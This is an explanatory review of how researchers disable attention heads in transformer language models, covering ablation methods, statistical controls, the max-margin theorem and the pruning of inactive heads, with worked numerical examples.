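# Effects of disabling attention heads on token selection and context use in transformer language models

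## What does an attention head select, and what does disabling it mean?

A transformer language model predicts the next token in a text from the tokens before it. Tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Most of the network processes each token separately, and only attention carries information from one token to another. The model splits that work among many parallel attention heads, each of which assigns weights to the earlier tokens and passes on a weighted sum of the information they carry. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) screened five open-weight models from the Qwen and Gemma families, the largest with 9 billion parameters. Each model had between 128 and 1,152 candidate heads.

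To learn what a head does, researchers disable it, which is called ablation. They run the model with the head's contribution replaced by something uninformative and measure what gets worse. Inspecting the attention weights alone is misleading, though it takes less computation. Kadem and Zheng (2026) review the older evidence in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. Jain and Wallace (2019) showed that very different attention patterns could give the same prediction, and Serrano and Smith (2019) removed heavily attended tokens and often saw little change. Michel and colleagues (2019) disabled the 144 heads of BERT, an early transformer, one at a time and found that the heads with the highest average weights were not always the ones that mattered.

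### The residual stream

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers in small models and tens of thousands in the largest. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which contains the heads, followed by an MLP, a small network that processes each token's vector separately. Both blocks read the vector through a linear projection and add their result back to it. At any point, the vector is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers so far have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call it the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into one score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. The tokens with the highest logits are the most likely to come next.

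Because the residual stream is a sum, disabling one head removes one term. The immediate effect at that layer is limited to the missing term, but every later layer then receives a slightly different input and may respond differently.

### One head, step by step

Take the token at position $i$, with residual vector $x_i$. The head computes a query from it, and a key and a value from every token $j$ up to and including $i$:

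$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

The dot product of query and key scores how well token $j$ fits what position $i$ calls for. The head divides each score by $\sqrt{d_h}$, where $d_h$ is its internal width (often 64 or 128), and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_h})}$$

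Last, the head mixes the values by these weights and sends the mixture through its output projection:

$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

The head adds the vector $h_i$ to the residual stream at position $i$. Textbooks usually describe stacking the results of all heads and multiplying the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own block of the matrix and adding the outputs.

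Suppose there are three context tokens with scaled scores of 4, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3, so the weights are about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02 (rounding pushes the total slightly above 1). The head has selected the first token, giving it nearly all the weight because its score is three points above the next highest. Suppose also that all that matters about each token's content, after it has gone through $W_V$ and $W_O$, is how much it raises the logit of the correct next token, and that these amounts are 10, 2 and −4. The intact head then adds about 9.4 to that logit.

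Setting the head to zero removes all 9.4 from the correct token. With uniform weights of one third each, the head still adds (10 + 2 − 4)/3, or about 2.7. Its output is then an even blend in which the useful token makes up a third. In a context of 10,000 tokens, that token's share would be one ten-thousandth, and the blend would contain almost no information about it.

Softmax also makes a head's attention weights add up to 1, so the head must put weight on some tokens even when none are relevant. This is a common explanation for attention sinks, which are tokens (usually the first) that receive much attention but carry little meaning.

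Many current models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads keep separate queries but share one set of keys and values. Zeroing one head's output affects only that head, but editing the shared key or value matrix changes every head in the group. The result of such an edit is therefore attributable to the group, not to a single head.

### Where a head reads and what it writes

The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ affect only how much weight the head gives each token, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ affect only what it passes on from those tokens. Elhage and colleagues call these two parts the QK circuit and the OV circuit. If two later positions give an earlier token the same weight, they receive exactly the same contribution from it.

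In real heads, the QK and OV circuits can differ a lot in complexity. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined heads of Claude Haiku 3.5, a commercial model from Anthropic. One is a loose kind of induction head (a head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that followed it). In a rhyming text, it attends from "gleam" back to the line break after "dream". Its QK circuit matches the vowel sound instead of the identical token, but its OV circuit copies the line break as an ordinary induction head would. Another head helps with multiple-choice questions. In every example they inspected, its OV circuit copies content stored at the attended token, while its QK circuit pairs "about to give the answer" at the current position with "this is the relevant content" at an earlier one. So a model can lose an answer because the head attends to the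 wrong token, or because it attends to the right token but fails to copy its content.

An attention head selects a position, rather than a word, based on the vector there. Earlier heads may have written to that vector, so the token alone may not explain the selection. Luger and colleagues give an example from a text about a trip to Zambia, in which a head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and had written Zambia-related information at the position of "a", which the later head used. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

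The same study found that a head known for tracking the length of a line of text also links the two halves of years such as 1776 and the fragments of long words. Disabling the head to study one of these functions therefore removes the other two as well.

### Context use and stored knowledge

A model can answer a question using information in the prompt, which is called context use, or using knowledge stored during training, which papers call parametric knowledge. Kadir and colleagues built a task that isolates context use. The prompt contains a record with a website's domain name and IP address, and the model is asked to copy one of them. It only has to find a string and reproduce it, so it needs no knowledge about the world. As a control, they ask the same question without the record.

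Some stored knowledge does not need heads. Elhage and colleagues note that the direct path from a token's own vector to the output can hold facts such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack". That path depends only on the current token, so in models that consist of attention alone, everything the model gets from its context must come through heads. Disabling heads can also hurt recall, since Kadir and colleagues cite work by Geva and colleagues in which heads in the upper layers extract a remembered attribute of a subject. Answers from memory and answers from context therefore do not divide neatly between MLPs and heads.

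Studies in this area often use two tests. A needle-in-a-haystack test hides one fact in a long irrelevant text and asks the model for it. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on 57 academic and professional subjects. Retrieval heads, which attend to the token the model is about to copy into its output, are clearly useful for the needle test. MMLU relies more on stored knowledge, although the model still has to read the answer options in the prompt.

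### Six ways to disable a head

"We ablated the head" can mean quite different operations.

| Method | What goes in | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | A zero vector in place of the head's output | Everything the head writes | The outputs of all other heads in the layer |
| Mean | The head's average output over reference texts | Whatever varies with the input | The constant part of the output |
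| Resample | The head's output on another prompt | Whatever differs between the two prompts | Whatever the prompts share, plus some information from the wrong prompt |
| Uniform attention | Equal weights on all tokens so far | The choice of where to read | Values and output projection, hence an even blend of the context |
| Query replacement | Another query vector | The current token's influence on where the head reads | Keys, values and output projection; the head still selects, for a foreign query |
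| Pattern-preserving | A zero output for the head, and the intact run's attention weights for the later heads | The content the head supplied | The places where all later heads read |

Zero ablation is the oldest and simplest method. Kadir and colleagues apply it at every position and rank heads by the average drop in the log-probability of the correct answer's first token, without using attention weights. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of reasoning models, decomposes a head's output into a mean and a deviation that depends on the input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. If the head in the worked example adds 3 to the correct logit on an average text, then zero ablation lowers that logit by 9.4 and mean ablation lowers it by 6.4. Which number is the fairer measure depends on whether the later layers rely on that constant 3.

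Mean ablation also requires choosing what to average over. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), which covers models of 360 million to 3 billion parameters, averages the head's last-token activation over 29 tasks and inserts the result just before the output projection. Averaging over so many tasks blurs the information about which task the prompt contains. An average over prompts from a single task could have kept that information and made the head look less important than it is.

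Resampling is the most targeted of the six because the experimenter picks the second prompt. Kadir and colleagues use one that contains the same record but asks for its category instead of its address. Replacing the head's output with its output from that prompt removes what the head writes in response to the address question, but keeps what it writes whenever a record is present. They also run the swap in reverse to check whether the output from the address prompt raises the address's probability under the category question. Both swaps affect only the final position, whereas their zero ablation covers the whole text, so the sizes of the effects are not directly comparable. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) uses a method with a similar name, "random ablation", which inserts the output of a different, randomly chosen head. This is cruder because the later layers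 receive a vector that the original head might never produce.

Uniform attention leaves a head's OV circuit running but stops its QK circuit from affecting the attention weights. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), position $i$, counting from 0, puts weight $1/(i+1)$ on each token up to and including itself. The paper confusingly calls this mean ablation. Uniform attention can still be useful. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) notes an earlier proof that it suffices to check whether brackets balance. (An average over all tokens gives the share of opening brackets.) When the paper forces uniform weights on every head of small models trained on bracket matching, some do worse on unfamiliar strings and some do better. If uniform attention has no measurable effect, the model therefore did not need the head's selection of tokens, but it may still have needed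 the head.

An experimenter can replace a head's query with one from another token or prompt, and the head still selects sharply, but perhaps the wrong tokens. An experimenter can also edit the head's weights, as *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) does in Pythia models with 14 and 410 million parameters. It sets a head's query and key matrices either to zero or to their values after the first training step. Zeroing the matrices makes all scores equal, apart from any bias terms, so the attention weights are uniform. Restoring the early values leaves the head active but poorly tuned.

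*How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) multiplies a head's matrices by a factor ε and calls the result "undifferentiated attention". That label fits if ε is small and the matrix is the query or key matrix. Shrinking the example's scores to 0.4, 0.1 and 0, for instance, flattens the attention weights to 0.41, 0.31 and 0.28. Shrinking the value or output matrix is a different intervention that the label doesn't describe, because it would leave the weights unchanged and push the head's output towards zero.

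Researchers can also disable only part of the OV or QK circuit. *Copy Suppression* (2023) does this to one head in GPT-2 Small that lowers the probability of words already in the text. In the OV circuit, it keeps only the part of each contribution that lowers the probability of the attended token itself. In the QK circuit, it replaces every contribution with its mean, except those from the tokens the model was most strongly predicting. If the model performs about as well after both changes, the proposed mechanism accounts for most of what the head does.

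Pattern-preserving ablation comes from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), and *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) describes the procedure. The experimenter runs the intact model and records every head's attention weights, then runs it again with the chosen head disabled and the recorded weights imposed on the others. Later heads compute their values from the altered residual stream but attend to the same positions with the same weights as before. The method is attractive because each head is a linear operation when all attention weights are frozen, so in a model without MLPs the ablation amounts to subtracting from the logits every term that passes through the disabled head. This does not hold in models with MLPs, which are nonlinear. Removing a head can shift an MLP's input enough to disrupt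 neurons that did not really use the head's content.

Because the method freezes later attention weights, it also misses the contribution of heads that matter because they affect where later heads attend. An induction head, for example, can find the right position only because an earlier head has recorded, at each token, which token came before it. If that earlier head is disabled and the later attention weights are frozen, the induction head still attends to the right position. The Zambian head would also keep its weight on "a". Aoyama and Wilcox found that full and pattern-preserving ablation gave similar results in one- and two-layer GPT-2-style models and in Pythia models of 70 to 410 million parameters. But they measured how well the models' predictions fit human reading times, which is weak evidence of whether the two methods would agree on finding a fact in a long prompt.

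### The max-margin theorem

Why would training produce heads that put 94 per cent of their weight on one token? Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism*, prove a result about this for a very small model. It has one attention unit, one trainable query vector $p$, and a fixed vector $v$ that turns the selected content into a prediction. For input $i$ with label $Y_i = \pm 1$, tokens $x_{it}$ and keys $k_{it}$, the output is

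$$f(X_i) = \sum_t \mathrm{softmax}(K_i p)_t \; v^\top x_{it}$$

where the rows of $K_i$ are the keys. Each token has a score $\gamma_{it} = Y_i\, v^\top x_{it}$, which measures how far it would push the prediction towards the correct label if it got all the weight. The optimal token is the one with the highest score. Now consider the shortest $p$ that ranks a chosen token $\alpha_i$ above all others in every input by a fixed margin:

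$$\min_p \|p\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad p^\top (k_{i\alpha_i} - k_{it}) \ge 1 \quad \text{for all } t \ne \alpha_i \text{ and all } i$$

A support vector machine, a classical method for separating two groups of points with the widest possible gap, solves this problem. By the theorem, gradient descent on $p$ makes the length of $p$ grow without limit while its direction approaches the solution. The growing length makes the selection sharp. For example, doubling the scores in the worked example to 8, 2 and 0 raises the first weight from 0.94 to 0.997.

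The conditions are strict. The loss must fall steadily as the prediction improves and have a bounded, well-behaved slope (the common logistic loss qualifies), the step size must be small, and some $p$ must exist that separates the chosen tokens from the rest. Gradient descent is guaranteed to converge to the globally optimal tokens from any starting point only when there is a single training input whose non-optimal tokens all have equal scores. With more inputs and arbitrary scores, it must start with a large enough $p$ in a narrow cone around a solution. That solution may be only locally optimal, meaning that its tokens score higher than the competing tokens at the margin but other tokens may score higher still. When $v$ and $p$ are trained together, the paper gives results for the best solution under a growing limit on their size, but not for gradient descent. Its test on real data uses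 a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 images, whose attention grew sparser as its attention weights grew larger, which agrees with the theory but doesn't test the conditions.

The theorem does not show which heads matter in a trained language model. It describes how one unit's weights develop during training, without other heads, later layers or a residual stream in which contributions add up. Its "optimal" token is optimal relative to a fixed $v$ and a yes-or-no label. A head in the middle of a large network has neither, because the value of what it writes depends on how dozens of later blocks use it. The theorem also does not cover duplication. Elhage and colleagues remark that a head may not matter to a prediction simply because another head attends to the same token and has the same effect. Two such heads could each select the right token perfectly, and the prediction would suffer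 only if both were disabled.

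## How can one tell that the disabled head caused the drop?

A model can do worse after an ablation for reasons other than losing what the head selected. The code may have removed something other than the head, disabling almost any head may have done as much damage, or the replacement value may have disrupted the later layers. Accuracy can also fail to reveal a loss. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) examines these problems in GPT-2 small, an old model with 124 million parameters and 144 heads. The main run took just over three minutes on one computer without a GPU, so such checks require very little compute on a model of this size.

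The target task is copying. Each prompt lists four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and the model should produce the fourth. Huang generated 200 such prompts, using half to choose heads and the other half to measure their effects. Huang also used an unrelated task, adding two numbers between 1 and 20, to check whether the heads that matter for copying matter there too.

### Code that removes no single head

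GPT-2's attention block joins the outputs of its 12 heads end to end and multiplies the result by an output matrix, so every number that leaves the block can contain something from every head. An easy mistake when disabling one head is to zero a head-sized slice of the block's output, after the matrix has mixed the heads. This deletes a little of each head's contribution and leaves most of the intended head's contribution in place. The correct edit zeroes the head's slice before the multiplication, when each head's numbers are still separate.

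A small example shows the difference between disabling a head and zeroing an output channel. Suppose two heads produce the numbers 3 and 1. The first output channel adds the first head's number to twice the second's (3 + 2), and the second channel doubles the first head's number and subtracts the second's (6 − 1), so both channels equal 5. Correctly disabling the first head sets its number to 0, which leaves 2 and −1 in the channels. Zeroing the first output channel instead leaves 0 and 5, which wrongly removes the second head's contribution of 2 to the first channel and keeps the first head's contribution of 6 to the second.

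Huang found the faulty version in existing code that nobody had audited. On the copying prompts, its per-head effects are almost uncorrelated with those of the correct version (r = 0.057), and the two versions share none of their five most important heads. The result was the same in DistilGPT2, a smaller related model with 72 heads (r = 0.001, again no shared head). The two versions differ by an average of 0.067 nats per head (a nat is the unit of the natural logarithm of a probability). This is about a sixth of the average effect of the most important heads, 0.412 nats, although Huang calls the two comparable. But it is more than twice the average effect of a random head, so for ordinary heads the error is larger than the effect the researcher is trying to measure.

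One faulty codebase doesn't show how many published results contain the mistake, but the mistake is easy to test for. Huang's code checks that the edit zeroes exactly one head's slice of the matrix's input and leaves the rest unchanged, and that switching off the edit restores the original output.

### Scores with no room to move

GPT-2 small got none of the 200 additions right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy on them. On copying it scored 99.5 per cent, so accuracy could fall, but it may miss large changes in the model's predictions. The average log-probability of the correct word was −0.83 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 44 per cent. The model almost always chose the correct word because every other word was less probable. If disabling a head cut that 44 per cent to 30, accuracy would not change unless another word became more probable than the correct one. Log-probability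 could change on both tasks (the average on the additions was −7.44), so Huang used it both to choose the heads and to test them.

Probability and log-probability share this weakness with accuracy. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to experiments that replace a model's internal values, notes that adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Log-probability changes little near certainty. *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of Llama-2, notes that going from 99 to 99.9999 per cent adds only 0.01 nats, though the odds grow about ten-thousandfold. It therefore uses log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which rise by about 9.2 over the same step. Predictions in Huang's copying task are far enough from certainty that this problem with log-probability hardly matters.

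The choice of score can also change which parts of a model look important. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that in GPT-2 XL, the MLPs at the last word of a question's subject looked much more important when the score was probability than when it was the difference between two logits. The same problem could arise with attention heads.

The patching guide recommends continuous scores for searching but allows accuracy for confirming a claim, because people often care about whether the model gets the answer right. An experimenter can also choose questions on which accuracy has room to rise or fall. *Thought Anchors* (2025), a study of reasoning models, ablated heads on 32 mathematics problems that the intact model solved between 10 and 90 per cent of the time.

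### Compared with which other heads?

Disabling Huang's five chosen heads separately lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 nats on average on the held-out prompts, which cuts its probability by about a third. Huang never disabled all five heads at once, so the experiment doesn't measure how their effects combine.

The obvious test is to disable random heads and compare the effects. Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five from all 144 heads. Their average effect was 0.029 nats, and 90% of them fell between −0.033 and 0.113. Another 1,000 random sets, matched to the chosen heads layer by layer, averaged 0.051 nats. None of the 2,000 sets reached the chosen heads' effect of 0.412 nats. The p-value for each comparison is $(k+1)/(1000+1)$, where $k$ is the number of random sets with an effect at least as large as that of the chosen heads. Since $k$ was 0 in both comparisons, both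 p-values are about 0.001, the lowest possible with 1,000 draws.

The held-out half matters because the top five of 144 noisy estimates will usually include some that are large partly by chance, and measuring those heads again on the same prompts would count the chance part as an effect. Chance had little influence here, since the rankings of all the heads on the two halves correlated at 0.974. However, both halves came from the same template, so we can't tell from this agreement whether these heads matter for copying in ordinary text.

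Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test of that kind in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*. They chose five heads in Llama 3.1 8B using 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Zeroing these heads lowered accuracy by 40.6 points on the full GSM8K and by 60.2 points on a separate set of plain arithmetic questions. Zeroing heads chosen using the arithmetic questions caused similar drops on both sets.

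Without a control, a researcher can blame the chosen components for damage that removing any components would have caused. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports experiments that disabled single units, rather than heads, in models from seven families including Llama, Gemma and GPT-2. Replacing the 1 per cent of units most responsive to grammar with their mean values reduced performance on grammar questions by 7.88 per cent on average. Doing the same to random units reduced it by 5.82 per cent, nearly three quarters as much.

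*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) uses five random draws per comparison, which is too few to support a strong conclusion. With five draws, the lowest p-value Huang's formula can give is one in six. The paper instead reports a confidence interval around the average random effect, which shows how precisely the average is known but not how often a random set would do as much damage as the chosen one.

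The control heads should also come from the same layers as the chosen heads, because an early head's output reaches every later layer. *Thought Anchors* disabled 128, 256 or 512 of a model's roughly 1,900 heads, and its control disabled the same number in each layer. At 512, the chosen heads made up most of some late layers, so the control had to include some of them.

### Specific to copying, or needed for everything?

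Three of Huang's five heads are in the first layer, and a fourth is in the second. Because an induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer, the three in the first layer cannot be induction heads, even though copying a repeated sequence is the standard induction task. They may do something that GPT-2 needs for almost any text.

Huang's specificity test subtracts each head's effect on the additions from its effect on copying. The difference averaged 0.139 nats for the chosen heads and 0.011 for random heads. The chosen heads also had an effect of about 0.27 nats on the additions, two thirds of their effect on copying. About 8 in 100 random sets had a difference at least as large as the chosen heads did (p = 0.078). Huang had committed in advance to a single larger run, with 500 examples per task, and to reporting the result whatever it was. In that run the difference shrank to 0.056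 nats (p = 0.274), but the result of the comparison with matched controls still held.

The result for DistilGPT2 was the opposite. The difference was 0.492 nats, and no random set matched it (p = 0.001). With only two closely related models and one comparison task, it is hard to tell whether the models really differ. The comparison task is also weak because GPT-2 cannot add, so a lower log-probability on the sums cannot mean that it has lost that ability. It may only have become less likely to answer with a number.

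In newer models too, it is hard to tell whether the disabled heads caused the drop. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on six tasks, including addition and science questions. For each task, they collected the heads and MLP blocks that scored as important in at least half of 1,000 prompts. On 200 held-out prompts, zeroing this set usually hurt performance more than zeroing a random set with the same numbers of heads and MLP blocks, which is the usual evidence that a set matters. But zeroing the set from a different task hurt almost as much, with an average gap of 0.7 percentage points under one method of scoring components and 5.4 under another.

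Much of this comes from MLP blocks, which Li and Subramani included and Huang did not. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the sets for all six tasks, and 14 of those were MLP blocks. The other three were attention heads, one of which was an attention sink that put 7.9 times as much attention on the start-of-text marker as on the rest of the prompt. Which components count as "important" can also depend more on the scoring method than on the task. For the same task, the two methods' sets shared only 23 per cent of their combined members, while one method's sets for two different tasks shared 56 per cent.

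Bair and colleagues studied only heads and found much more specific effects. Disabling five mathematics heads lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on GSM8K by 40.6 points, but lowered its average score on four general benchmarks by only 1.0 point. They had first removed from their lists the heads that their search kept returning for different tasks, which they call universal heads. Disabling one of these, in the second layer of the same model, lowered mathematics scores by 81 points and general benchmark scores by 38. Without that filter, a search could have identified this head as a mathematics head, and a comparison with random heads would have seemed to confirm the mistake.

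The loss on general benchmarks may be small partly because of their format. GSM8K requires a worked solution of many tokens, any of which can go wrong, whereas on a question with fixed options the model mostly has to keep ranking the right option first. A better comparison would be an unrelated task that also requires a long answer and that the model does about as well as GSM8K.

### How much damage the replacement value does

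Even if the code is right and the controls are matched, zeroing a head can exaggerate the drop. Unlike mean ablation, zeroing also removes the head's average output, and later layers were trained on a residual stream that always contains something close to that average. Without it, they receive sums that never occurred in training and may fail even if the head had nothing useful to add for the prompt. Huang mentions this problem but did not run mean or resample ablation.

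Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the damage into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about the prompt that the component supplied. Spoofing is the harm that the replacement does, for instance by making later layers treat the prompt as a different one. To keep spoofing small, they look for the constant output $a$ that changes the model's predictions least:

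$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x \, L\big(M(x; a),\, M(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction for prompt $x$, $M(x;a)$ is its prediction with the component's output held at $a$, and $L$ measures how far apart the two predictions are. No replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average than the best constant, $a^*$. Zero and the mean are constants, so they cannot do better. Resampling inserts a random value, so its average loss is an average over constants, none of which does better than $a^*$. Any damage these methods do beyond that of $a^*$ must be spoofing, because $a^*$ carries no more information about the particular prompt than they do.

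Li and Janson measured this in GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the model should continue with "John". For the median head or MLP block, the best constant caused only 11.1 per cent of the loss caused by zeroing, 33.0 per cent of the loss from mean ablation and 17.7 per cent of the loss from resampling. As a measure of deletion, the usual zeroing result was therefore about nine times too large. The methods also ranked the components differently. Li and Janson compared each ranking with one from a targeted swap, which takes the replacement from the same sentence with other names. The correlation was 0.907 for the best constant, 0.825 for the mean and 0.590 for zero.

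The best constant can instead understate a head's importance. When fitted on prompts from a single task, it can encode whatever those prompts have in common. If a head signals that a name should come next, the constant can supply that signal for every prompt, and the head will look dispensable. Unlike zeroing, fitting the constant also requires an optimisation run for each component.

GPT-2 may be close to the worst case for zeroing. In the study of grammatical units, the losses from zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.988 or higher in the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, at 0.766 in Gemma and at only 0.541 in GPT-2. The average activation in the first group is almost exactly zero, so the two methods insert nearly the same value, but in GPT-2 it is often far from zero. These correlations are for units rather than heads, but Li and Subramani repeated their experiments on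 Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions as with zeroing.

*Thinking Sparks!* compares heads that became active only after a model was trained on reasoning with heads that were active only before that training. In a pilot on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, mean ablation of five heads from either group lowered the score on AMC, a set of competition mathematics problems, from about 60 to about 50. The paper's main results use zeroing instead, partly because mean ablation hardly separated the two groups and partly because competition problems vary too much in length and content for any reference average to fit them well.

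The second reason is sound, but the first is less convincing, because two groups of heads that cause the same loss may simply matter equally. Zeroing did distinguish the groups on AMC, where the score fell from 66.2 to 59.0 without the new heads and to 53.0 without the old ones. One would expect the opposite order if the new heads were the ones that matter for reasoning. On the 2025 AIME, a harder competition, the new heads did matter more. The score fell from 26.6 to 16.6 without them and to 23.3 without the old ones, but that 6.7-point difference is only two of 30 problems. The comparison also includes no random heads. *Thinking Sparks!* treats a large loss from zeroing only as evidence that the model needs the heads when nothing replaces them.

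### From an effect to a mechanism

Each addition to the experiment rules out one more explanation of the drop.

| Design | What it supports | What could still explain the drop |
|---|---|---|
| A correct ablation and a score with room to move | Disabling the head has an effect | Many other heads might have the same effect |
| The same, on held-out prompts, against many random heads from the same layers | The head matters more than comparable heads | The model may need the head for every task |
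| The same, with other tasks that the model can do | The head matters more for this task than for others | The replacement value may disturb this task more than the others |
| Further tests of what the head reads and writes | A particular account of how the head works | The test may produce the right output by a route the intact model never uses |

For GPT-2 small, Huang claims no more than the second row. A small effect is even weaker evidence that the head doesn't contribute, because another head may do the same job or later layers may make up for the loss.

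The doubt in the last row applies mainly to experiments that insert a value and get the expected answer. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions push a model's internal values away from those it normally produces. This is sometimes harmless because later layers ignore the difference, but it can also activate a hidden pathway that gives the right output for the wrong reason. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) adds that nobody knows for certain which interventions on a real network succeeded for the right reason, because there is no known correct mechanism to check against.

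Independent evidence about what a head attends to helps more than another ablation would. Two of the mathematics heads in Llama 3.1 8B account for about 35 points of the 40.6-point drop that Bair and colleagues measured on GSM8K. Nikankin and colleagues had already found that one of these heads tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. Bair and colleagues identified the same pair using only accuracy scores. This agreement makes it quite likely that the heads fetch the numbers. They are only part of the mechanism, however, since the model did poorly in preliminary experiments where Bair and colleagues kept a task's own heads and disabled most of the others.

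## Which heads can be removed or restricted with little loss?

The idea that transformers can lose some heads with little effect comes from research on machine translation. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) disabled heads in two trained models. The first was an English-to-French model that Ott and colleagues trained in 2018, using the large design from the original 2017 transformer work, with 16 heads in each attention layer. The second was BERT, which Michel and colleagues had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The translation model's encoder, which represents the source sentence, has 96 heads. When the researchers zeroed these heads one at a time, only eight of the removals changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount, and four of those eight improved it.

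Removing heads singly shows only that the model can spare each one while it still has all the others. To remove many at once, Michel and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a switch $\xi_h$, which is 1 for an intact head and 0 for a disabled one, and estimated the head's importance from how strongly the loss $\mathcal{L}$ reacts to the switch:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h} \right|$$

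They then removed heads in order, starting with the least important. The translation model could lose about 20 per cent of its heads and BERT about 40 per cent before the scores fell noticeably, and beyond that they fell sharply. On three other language tasks, BERT could lose 50 to 60 per cent. So although most heads could be removed individually with little loss, the translation model could not lose most of its heads at once.

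The exception they found is in the layers that matter most for context use, the separate attention layers through which this kind of translation model draws on the source sentence as it writes. When Michel and colleagues cut the last of these layers down to its single best head, the model lost 13.6 of its 36 points on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. Doing the same to most other layers lowered the score little or not at all. The model still produced reasonable translations with only a fifth of the heads left in either of the other two types of attention layer, but removing more than 60 per cent of the heads that draw on the source ruined the translations. Today's language models have no separate layers for this, so the heads that draw on the text are mixed in with the others.

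Voita and colleagues also studied translation in 2019. They identified the important heads, described them by what they attend to (neighbouring positions, grammatically related words or rare words), and used gradient descent to learn which heads to switch off. They similarly concluded that the specialised heads contribute the most and the rest can be pruned.

### Why a head can be nearly off

In current language models, many heads put most of their weight on the first token. Such an attention sink usually has a very short value vector, so a head that attends to it adds almost nothing. Before the output projection, the head's output splits into two parts:

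$$\sum_j a_j v_j = a_0 v_0 + \sum_{j \ge 1} a_j v_j$$

Suppose the first token gets a weight of 0.95 and its value vector has length 0.1, while all the other value vectors have length 10. The head's output then has a length of at most 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 10, or about 0.6. If the head put all its weight on one of the other tokens, its output would have length 10. Softmax doesn't allow a head to attend to nothing, but attending mostly to a token with a very short value vector has almost the same effect.

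The weight on the first token is still an imperfect guide to whether a head is off. If a head puts a weight of 0.6 on the sink, the remaining 0.4 could still produce an output of length 4. A head can also divide its attention among several near-empty tokens. The sink isn't always the first token, either. Qwen2.5-7B tends to use the second, and OLMo-2-7B uses two tokens. These examples come from *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which looks for the measurement that best identifies heads a model can do without.

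The study compared six scores for choosing which heads to zero, in 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Two scores use only the attention weights, either the average weight on the first token or how concentrated the weights are overall. Two use the length of the value vectors, either the first token's or the average. The last two use the length of the head's output, either at the last token or averaged over all tokens. Dividing each score by its average in the same layer gives another six. For each prompt, the code scored every head and zeroed those beyond a threshold.

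On average, this removed 12.2 per cent of the heads while keeping MMLU accuracy within 1 per cent of the original. Choosing heads by their weight on the first token removed only 4.6 per cent. The best single measure was a head's average output length relative to its layer, which ranked first in eight of the 14 models and in the top three in 13. The share of removable heads ranged from 5.8 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 20.6 per cent in one version of OLMo-2-7B. The average share was higher on two other multiple-choice tests, at 21.4 per cent on PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and 14.5 per cent on WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to).

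The comparison somewhat favours the new scores, because the 12.2 per cent comes from whichever of 11 scores worked best for each model on the test itself, while the 4.6 per cent comes from one fixed score. But one of the new scores, relative output length, also does better on its own. In the three models for which they report it separately, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues removed 8.6 per cent of heads on average using this score, against 2.6 per cent using the first-token weight.

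Some of the heads counted as inactive had outputs that were small but not close to zero. Flagging 15 per cent of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct on MMLU required a threshold of 0.457, so a head counted as inactive if its output was less than about 46 per cent as long as the layer's average. Flagging the same share by first-token weight required a threshold of only 0.077. A head that puts 8 per cent of its weight on the first token does not attend mainly to it, which helps explain why this score did so badly on the OLMo models.

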